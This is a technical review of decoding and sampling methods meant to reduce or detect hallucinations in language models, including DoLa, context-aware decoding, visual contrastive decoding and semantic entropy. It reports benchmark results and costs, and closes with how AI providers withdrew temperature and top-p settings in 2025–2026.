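PruneCD, Yu and colleagues' method, replaces the early layer with a copy of the model that skips a few layers but still runs to the end. This weaker model's probabilities are much more informative than the early layer's, with an average entropy of 2.27. On TruthfulQA, the combined score, which is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, rose from 37% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by half a point. Yu and colleagues explain that on TruthfulQA the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly said why it was uncertain, which the automatic judges accepted as both truthful and informative. Such replies may well be better than guesses, but the higher score does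 not show that the method recovered more facts.

### What re-ranking cannot recover

All these methods only rerank candidates to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. DoLa therefore cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge.

The plausibility constraint further limits DoLa's benefit to cases where the right answer's probability is already fairly close to that of the top answer, as Geneva's was in the painter example. In the earlier question about the Volvo B58 bus, "Volvo" was only about a sixtieth as likely as "BMW", so the constraint would have discarded the right answer regardless of the early layers' outputs.

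DoLa can also make a model that has learned few facts much less accurate. With GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it cut accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the layers of such a small model are too similar for a useful comparison.

### Who can use it

DoLa needs the output of a model's intermediate layers, which providers do not normally send to customers. In practice, therefore, only the provider or someone running an open-weight model can use DoLa.

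Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used to include DoLa in Transformers, its widely used program for running them. The code is now in a separate repository, and users have to request it by name and allow the downloaded code to run. There is no sign that vLLM, the serving program Roig used, has built-in support for DoLa, or that any provider has said it uses DoLa or SLED in a product. Google released SLED's code for use with open models, and its announcement does not mention Gemini.

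Speed may be one obstacle to using DoLa. Zhang and colleagues found that it increased the time per token by 2% to 56%, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 8% in the original paper. A provider using DoLa would slow down every answer, including those that greedy decoding already gets right.

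## Comparing outputs with and without the evidence

Context-aware decoding (CAD) takes its weaker set of predictions from the same model with the supplied document removed, rather than from an earlier layer as DoLa does. It then favours the tokens that the document makes more likely. In 2023, CAD made several models follow documents much more closely. In newer chat models, it helps when a document contradicts what the model learned in training, but it also makes some correct answers wrong. Researchers have also used the idea to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a picture, though control experiments suggest that most of those gains have other causes.

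### Subtracting what the model remembers

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced CAD in *Trusting Your Evidence* with an example. They gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", probably because its training data predated the third win.

CAD runs the model twice at every step, once with the document and once with only the question, and combines the two sets of logits:

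$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}(x) - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}(x)$$

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, so each token's new probability is proportional to $p_{\text{with}}^{1+\alpha} / p_{\text{without}}^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the document more influence.

Suppose there are only two candidates, the answer that the document supports and the answer that the model remembers.

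| | Supported answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| With the document | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the supported answer gets $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$ and the remembered answer gets $0.6^2/0.9 = 0.4$, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. CAD would therefore change the greedy decoding choice from the remembered answer to the supported one.

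The formula doesn't measure whether the document is true. If the document were wrong and the model's memory right, the same arithmetic would double the probability of the false answer.

### The gains of 2023

The main test was NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose supporting passages have the correct name replaced by a random one. A model scores a point for answering with the replacement name. Shi and colleagues also tested the original questions and passages. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and used greedy decoding with and without CAD.

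| Model, ordinary decoding → CAD | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8% → 32.1% | 16.1% → 36.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.3% → 33.6% | 11.7% → 36.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 81.8% → 80.3% | 71.4% → 73.3% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

The planted names are false, so a higher score in the last column means that the model repeated more false statements. Following the document is the right behaviour in a test of grounding, and it is useful when the document is newer than the training data, but here it does not improve factual accuracy.

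CAD also made news summaries more consistent with their sources. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and top-p at 0.9, LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic consistency measure rose from 76.8 to 87.8 for one set of articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 for another.

Models without instruction tuning, which often ignored the passage, gained the most. FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned, already gave the planted name more than 70% of the time and gained only 2 to 4 points. It also lost 1.5 to 3 points on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same questions, but newer models show a similar loss on several question sets.

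### Spoiling correct answers

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested CAD on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the test passages contradicted common knowledge and others were ordinary. The scores below combine word overlap with the correct answer and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. All the methods used sampling.

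| Method | Contradictory passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Prompt to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| CAD with that prompt | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

On ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors, a larger share than a second ordinary sample did. One passage said the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had "the two longest winning streaks" and that the longest was 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3 8B answered "111" with ordinary sampling and "two" with CAD.

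The formula can do this whenever the model already knows the answer. Suppose the right answer's probability is 0.9 without the passage and 0.7 with it, because the passage also mentions a plausible wrong number. At $\alpha = 1$, CAD lowers the right answer to 0.38 and raises the wrong one to 0.62. The more likely an answer is without the passage, the more CAD subtracts from its score. Lee and colleagues also found that CAD did the most harm to answers that were already likely without the passage.

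The paper's own method, Accept-or-Repair, first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements from contrastive methods. On ordinary passages, it made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. The check suits short answers copied from a text, but it would reject a correct paraphrase, and it does not test whether the passage is true.

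CAD's advantage over a simple instruction also depends on the model and the decoding. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on four models with greedy decoding. The average score over both kinds of passage was 66.6 for greedy decoding alone, 67.3 with CAD and 68.3 with the prompt to answer only from the passage. With sampling, CAD left Llama 3.1 70B's average at 68.9, while the prompt raised it to 73.4. CAD lowered the average of OLMo 2 13B, another open-weight model, from 68.6 to 60.1.

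A document can also mislead the model without answering the question. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a model that correctly answered that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. When they supplied a passage about a major announcement in 1978, the model changed its answer to 1978, with or without CAD. In another case, the passage correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore. The model answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but with CAD it named Richard Harris, the first actor to play the role.

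Tao and Agrawal's method ignores the document at any step where the document barely changes the model's predictions and the model is confident without it. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, ignoring the document at these steps avoided CAD's losses on ordinary passages but limited the gain on contradictory ones to 0.3 points.

Search systems often return irrelevant documents, so these failures matter in practice. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a simple version of CAD that used only the top-ranked search result. This version beat most other decoding methods when the search results were good, but its performance fell significantly as the results got worse.

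In Lee and colleagues' test, the second run added only 18% to the tokens processed because it left out the passage, which was much longer than the question and answer. For a long answer about a short document, the second run would nearly double the tokens processed. CAD also needs the logits for every candidate token. Tao and Agrawal could not run it on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not provide those logits.

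### Faithful but stilted replies

Following a document more closely can make conversational replies less natural. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, describe a basketball fan who asks whether the model knows that Stephen Curry has a brother. A reply that recites the brother's playoff record and trade history from the supplied text is faithful to that text but hardly answers the fan.

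They compared decoding methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using automatic scores for variety, coherence and faithfulness to the supplied text.

| Decoding | Diversity | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 86.9 |
| Top-p | 35.6 | 57.2 | 79.7 |
| CAD | 29.2 | 52.8 | 90.4 |
| Collaborative decoding | 35.6 | 57.6 | 90.8 |

Yang and colleagues' own method, collaborative decoding, adds the predictions made without the document instead of subtracting them, because those predictions contain more natural phrasing. On its own, this would bring back memorized errors. In the example above, mixing the two sets of logits equally would lower the probability of the supported answer from 0.40 to 0.21. The method therefore gives the document more weight when the two sets of predictions differ or when the predictions made without it are uncertain, then reranks the leading candidates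 by how closely they relate to the document.

The results suggest that a decoding rule can improve variety without losing faithfulness. However, on a third measure of expressiveness, collaborative decoding scored 29.9, about the same as greedy decoding (30.0) and below top-p (34.3).

### From documents to pictures

Models that take images as input often mention objects that are not in them. Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding in 2023 to reduce this. It uses the CAD formula, but the second run uses the image with random noise added instead of omitting the image. The noise hides visual detail, so the model should rely more on what usually appears in such scenes. Subtracting the predictions made from the noisy image should therefore remove guesses that are not based on the actual image. The method also applies the plausibility constraint that DoLa uses.

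Much of the supporting evidence came from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "Yes" for half of them. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that visual contrastive decoding scores well on POPE without making models better at identifying what is in an image.

They first argue that the method mainly makes models answer "Yes" more often. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, answered "Yes" to 39.2% of one set of questions. Adding noise to the pictures lowered this to 28.2%, so the noise made the model miss objects instead of inventing them. Subtracting predictions that lean towards "No" pushes the final answer towards "Yes". For example, if the probability of "Yes" is 0.45 with the real picture and 0.28 with the noisy one, the formula gives 0.63 at $\alpha = 1$, whether or not the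 object is there.

On that set, visual contrastive decoding raised the share of "Yes" answers to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, 54.0% of the model's answers were already "Yes". The method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues then tried two crude ways of getting more "Yes" answers. They either added an instruction to answer "Yes" if possible or changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. The table gives accuracy on the first set of questions.

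| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Qwen-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Instruction to prefer "Yes" | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The methods may work differently despite their equal scores, since they could correct different questions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* provides more direct evidence from 9,000 POPE questions. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed it further towards "Yes" in 96.5% of cases. Replacing the adjustment for each question with the average adjustment raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, so tailoring the adjustment to the picture lowered accuracy.

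### Nearly greedy sampling

Yin and colleagues' second argument is that the plausibility constraint can make sampling give the same answer as greedy decoding. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a phone that was not in the picture. The constraint removes "Yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "No", so sampling always gives "No", as greedy decoding does.

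They tested the constraint without contrast on three models and three sets of questions. It raised accuracy over ordinary sampling by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, while full visual contrastive decoding raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. They estimate the constraint's effect at about 2.5% and attribute nearly all of the improvement to it, but in their results its share is about 70% on average. The rest could come from the shift towards "Yes", which also occurred in these tests.

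A yes-or-no test could exaggerate both problems, so picture descriptions are a useful check. *Rethinking the Effectiveness* measured how many descriptions of 500 photographs mentioned an object that was not in the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
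| Constraint without contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Removing the contrast and keeping the constraint gave better descriptions for all three models. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size also helped, cutting LLaVA-1.5's rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. The test covers only 80 kinds of object, but that limit applies equally to every method.

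### Moving the contrast into attention

In *Beyond Logits*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) partly answer the critique, although they do not discuss it. Their method, attention contrastive decoding, compares the attention the model gives each part of its input when shown the real picture and when shown the noisy one. At $\alpha = 1$, it doubles each part's attention from the real picture, then subtracts the attention from the noisy picture wherever that was higher than the original value. A region with attention of 0.10 in the real picture and 0.06 in the noisy one ends up at 0.20, while a region with 0.10 and 0.14 ends up at 0.06.

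The method does not use the plausibility constraint, so the constraint cannot explain its gains. With sampling, the method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 54.1% to 51.0%. Visual contrastive decoding reduced it to 51.8% with the constraint but only to 53.4% without it. The constraint therefore accounted for about 70% of visual contrastive decoding's improvement, which supports Yin and colleagues' argument.

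The gains under greedy decoding are weaker evidence than they seem because the paper gives no result for greedy decoding alone. It reports a rate of 50.5% for attention contrastive decoding and 51.6% for visual contrastive decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness* reports 50.0% for the same model with greedy decoding alone. The experiments differ in their details, so the half-point difference means little, but these results provide no evidence that attention contrastive decoding does better than greedy decoding alone.

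This method also shifts answers towards "Yes". On the hardest POPE questions, the published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" about 44% of the time with ordinary sampling and 58% with this method. Its reported accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.2%. Qwen-VL's share of "Yes" answers rose from about 40% to 48%, close to the correct 50%, and its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.2%.

LLaVA-1.5, the only model in the greedy test, was three years old when the paper appeared. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model, but do not report a greedy comparison for it. The 8-billion-parameter version mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 23.2% of its descriptions with ordinary decoding, 22.6% with visual contrastive decoding and 20.8% with their attention method. On another yes-or-no test, visual contrastive decoding garbled 69% of this model's outputs, often with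 endless strings of non-English tokens, while the attention method garbled none.

Both methods are slower than ordinary decoding because they add a second run, which has to process a whole picture. On LLaVA-1.5, a POPE question took 0.28 seconds with ordinary decoding, 0.54 with visual contrastive decoding and 0.49 with attention contrastive decoding.

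## Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree

Random sampling can also reveal when an answer is unreliable. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was reason enough to trust none of them. Several methods automate this check by sampling multiple answers to a question and treating disagreement as a warning. They detect many invented details but miss errors that a model repeats every time. The samples have also proved easier to use for deciding when a model should abstain than for producing a more accurate answer.

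### Semantic entropy, step by step

The best-known of these methods is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, presented in the journal *Nature*. It has four steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
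3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.
4. Abstain, or warn the user, if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

In the simplest version, the entropy depends only on the share of answers $p_c$ in each group $c$:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten answers split 8, 1 and 1, the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.64. If they split 4, 3 and 3, it is about 1.09. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ.

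Without the grouping step, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers, and the model would look uncertain even though all three answers mean the same thing. But strict grouping can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

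At a temperature of 0, all ten samples are practically identical, so the entropy is 0 whether or not the model knows the answer. In the painter example, the entropy of the four cities' probabilities rises from 0 at a temperature of 0 to 0.81 at 0.5, 1.14 at 1 and 1.31 at 2. An entropy threshold therefore suits only the temperature it was chosen for. Very high temperatures are also unsuitable, because they make the answers vary even on questions that the model can answer reliably.

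Longer texts need a different procedure, because two biographies of the same person can differ without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Manakul and colleagues' SelfCheckGPT (2023) instead compares the original text with other samples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, give one version of its score:

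$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{similarity}(y_i, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the answer from greedy decoding and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the samples. A high score means the samples differ from $\hat{y}$, so $\hat{y}$ is suspect.

### Results on early chat models

Researchers usually score these detectors by the chance that they rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

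The method also detected errors better than asking the model directly, in a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. It can catch the kind of error a model made about the drug sotorasib. When asked what the drug targets, the model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

These models are now old. Gao and colleagues obtained similar scores for semantic entropy, 0.77 to 0.86, but again with Llama 2 and an early Mistral model. Their version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.61 to 0.75.

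### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time, and semantic entropy will then be 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors, which can come from misconceptions in the training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 were all wrong and had the same meaning. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition makes low scores almost inevitable, because it selects errors on which the samples agree.

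More importantly, they found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions than smaller ones, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for disagreement between answers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

Disagreement between samples can be a weak warning of error on medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Agreement, where 100% means that every sample chose the same option, averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

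*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, also reported disappointing results with newer models. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4 across seven sets of questions and tasks. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which a model hallucinated.

However, the grouping method may explain part of this. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its overall meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar, instead of testing whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure would probably look almost identical under this method, even though one is false. The 99% came from financial summaries, so the results do not show that the original method would have done as badly.

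Sampled answers can disagree even when all of them are correct. For one question about how many people serve on a criminal jury, the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

### Which temperature detects errors best?

Temperature can greatly affect how often a model abstains under a simple agreement rule. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a procedure that produces one answer at a temperature of 0 and several more at 1, then returns the first answer only if at least half of the others agree with it. In the painter example, the first answer is "Lyon". With ten further samples at a temperature of 1, "Lyon" passes the test 62% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it would pass 94% of the time, although lowering the temperature adds no information about the painter.

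This makes a low temperature risky, as the results in *HACK* also suggest. But a higher temperature reduces agreement on correct answers too, so it helps detect wrong answers only if it reduces agreement on them more.

Pawar and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 and 1.2 and found no consistent benefit from more varied answers. The clearest contrast they report between question types is for a trained classifier that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities. On ambiguous trivia questions, it scored highest at 0.5 (0.700) and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored highest at 1.2 (0.706), compared with 0.634 at 0.5. Each set had only about 200 questions, so the second difference could easily be due to chance, but the first is probably too large to be.

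*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested a narrower range with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Temperature 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

SelfCheckGPT improved slightly as temperature rose, while semantic entropy hardly changed. SelfCheckGPT also outperformed semantic entropy here, whereas Gao and colleagues found the opposite, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the model and the version used.

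*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested a related signal for reasoning models. It sampled several completions after each step of a model's reasoning and checked whether their entropy moved steadily in one direction. Answers that met this condition were more accurate than the others by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. The gap showed no trend with temperature, and with 300 problems, the differences between temperatures could be noise.

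Gao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.5 to 1 and chose 0.8, partly for speed. Their method reuses calculations when several answers begin with the same words, which happens more often at low temperatures. Their choice is therefore not evidence that a temperature of 0.8 is best for detecting errors. Together, the studies give no reason to prefer one temperature between about 0.6 and 1 for every task, so developers have to test temperatures in that range on their own questions.

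### From detection to correction

A detector reduces false statements only by withholding answers or sending them for further checks, and does not supply the right answer. The obvious way to get the right answer from the samples is to take a majority vote. Wang and colleagues introduced this method for reasoning problems in 2023 and called it self-consistency.

Voting helps little when the most common answer is wrong. In the painter example, a vote among enough samples always selects "Lyon", as greedy decoding does. When Wind and colleagues took votes on the radiology questions, usually among 20 samples, average results changed by no more than 1 percentage point.

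Voting is harder for open-ended text, because two long answers are rarely identical. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) addresses this with Sample & Select, a method that chooses one sentence at a time. It draws five versions of the next sentence with a top-p of 0.9. For each version, it counts how many of the five contain each of its words and averages the counts. It then adds the version with the highest average to the text and repeats the process.

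Suppose four of the five samples read "She was born in 1961" and one reads "She was born in 1962". The first four words appear in all five samples, "1961" in four and "1962" in one. Averaging these counts over the words in each sentence gives the first a score of $(5+5+5+5+4)/5 = 4.8$ and the second 4.2, so the method selects 1961.

Malon and Zhu tested the method on news summaries, so their results concern grounding rather than recall. With Llama 2 13B on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the method scored 0.619 on an automatic measure of whether the article supported the summary, compared with 0.447 for greedy decoding and 0.436 for DoLa. On a second measure, based on questions about the summary, it scored 0.642, barely above beam search at 0.637.

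Human judges also compared the Llama 2 summaries. The table gives the share of their ratings in each category.

| Rating of the sentence | CNN/Daily Mail, beam search | CNN/Daily Mail, Sample & Select | BBC, beam search | BBC, Sample & Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 69.0% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Not supported by the article | 8.5% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Contradicts the article | 4.1% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

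In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the combined share of unsupported and contradictory sentences fell from 12.6% to 8.1%. In summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, it stayed at about 8.5% because an increase in contradictions offset the fall in unsupported sentences. The judges did not rate summaries from greedy decoding.

Later methods extend the idea, but there is less evidence that they reduce false statements in the final text. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) train a model to produce a compact summary of each answer's meaning and select the answer most similar to the rest. The method beat earlier selection methods on average across 11 benchmarks, but these measure accuracy on a range of tasks rather than the number of false claims. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for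 Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses agreement on individual facts to train the model, which might remove the need for extra samples when the model is used.

### The cost of extra answers

Checking for agreement typically takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as producing one answer, according to Gao and colleagues. Grouping the answers adds to this. If all ten answers differ, semantic entropy needs 45 comparisons, each with up to two tests of whether one answer implies the other. Long texts take even more computation because every claim needs its own questions and answers. Selecting among existing samples takes little computation by comparison, and Oh and Lee's method adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

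Gao and colleagues made their system 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast by reusing shared calculations, and average detection scores changed little. A developer can also save money by checking only questions where a false answer would do serious harm.

### What an outside checker loses

Developers can no longer change the temperature of several leading models, but they can still check for agreement if the fixed setting produces varied answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, a common default. Developers cannot, however, tune the temperature for their task or request a separate answer at a temperature near 0. They may also not notice if the provider changes a hidden setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the painter question's entropy from 1.14 to 0.81, so a system with an entropy threshold of 1 would stop flagging it.

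Semantic entropy normally weights each answer by its probability, but if the provider withholds token probabilities, simply counting answers works about as well. In Gao and colleagues' eight comparisons, the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.003.

Token probabilities matter most when every sample agrees, because the model may still have given another token nearly as much probability at the decisive point, such as a year. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score combines this uncertainty between tokens with differences in confidence between samples. On questions where all the samples agreed, the score was typically higher for hallucinations than for accurate answers on six of the seven sets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the set, scored as less uncertain than a typical accurate answer.

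This check is less effective when a model gives limited access to its token probabilities. On finance and law questions, TopK scored 0.621 when it had the probability of one token at each step and 0.721 when it had three. GPT-5.4 returned only one probability per step, even when Pawar and colleagues requested five.

Token probabilities can also replace some of the sampling. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically report probabilities as they would be at a temperature of 1, regardless of the temperature used to generate the text. A single answer can therefore show that "Lyon" had a probability of only 0.50, even if greedy decoding chose it. Without reported probabilities, a checker has to estimate that figure from repeated answers, and with ten samples the standard error is about 16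 percentage points.

Another option is to vary the questions. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that turns each important detail of an answer into a new question and asks it at a temperature of 0. If a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006 but answers a direct question with 1978, 1986 and 2022, the mismatch reveals the error. The method took an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, compared with 20 samples for SelfCheckGPT, but one version of SelfCheckGPT was more accurate on some tests. The method also checks token probabilities, which raised its detection score by 1% to 18%, so it loses some accuracy when a provider doesn't provide them.

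A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one repeats across samples, known as self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had an open-weight model read another model's answers, then trained a small classifier on the reading model's internal calculations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, a classifier that used only the larger Llama model's calculations scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one that used Qwen's own. Training the classifier requires answers already marked as right or wrong, but the method needs only the text of the answers from the model being checked.

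## How AI companies withdrew sampling settings from developers

At the start of 2025, most commercial models let developers set the temperature of each request. By late 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did not. Developers probably lost little factual accuracy, because large models are about equally accurate at any temperature from 0 to 1. The change matters more to developers who need repeatable answers and to researchers who want to separate a model's own errors from those added by random sampling.

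### From new defaults to errors

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and the developer guides that Google publishes for its Gemini models.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini, a reasoning model, takes no sampling settings |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Default temperature in the developer console rises from 0 to 1 |
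| May 2025 | Anthropic | Default top-p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top-p, but not both |
| November 2025 | Google | Developers should leave Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| July 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings |
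| August 2026 | Anthropic | The new Python library no longer offers the three settings |

Whether OpenAI allows sampling settings depends on whether the model is reasoning. In the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, developers compiled a table of what each model accepts and noted that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another developer tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano and got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1.

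Some later models accept temperature and top-p when the developer turns reasoning off by setting the effort to "none". That was GPT-5.2's default, so a request with a temperature and no effort setting worked. According to a complaint in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, the same kind of request worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.5 because the default had changed. GPT-5.6 still has the "none" level, but OpenAI removed it from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to LiteLLM, a program that connects developers to many providers, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature while reasoning is on. If its reasoning is always on, it never accepts one, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, probably follows the same rule.

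Anthropic started by changing its defaults in February 2025. Until then, new prompts in its console ran at a temperature of 0, while requests from a finished product ran at 1 unless the developer chose otherwise. A developer could test a prompt at 0 and unknowingly release it at 1.

The May 2025 change in top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 was meant to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. A top-p of 0.999 excludes tokens that together hold at most 0.1% of the probability, while 0.99 can exclude up to 1%. If the excluded tokens held the full 1% at every step, at least one of them would appear in 99% of 500-token answers without the cutoff. Developers who preferred the old setting could change top-p back to 0.999.

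The ban on combining temperature and top-p soon covered more models. Anthropic listed it as a breaking change for developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, since requests that set temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.9 had worked before and now failed. Anthropic extended the stricter rule from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Sonnet 5 in June. It released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings, as on Fable 5.1. LiteLLM lists an error for any non-default temperature or top-p on Fable 5.1.

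Developers can still change sampling settings on older models, but only until those models are retired. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default settings in November 2026, though text produced with them may lack Anthropic's watermark. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to retire on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release.

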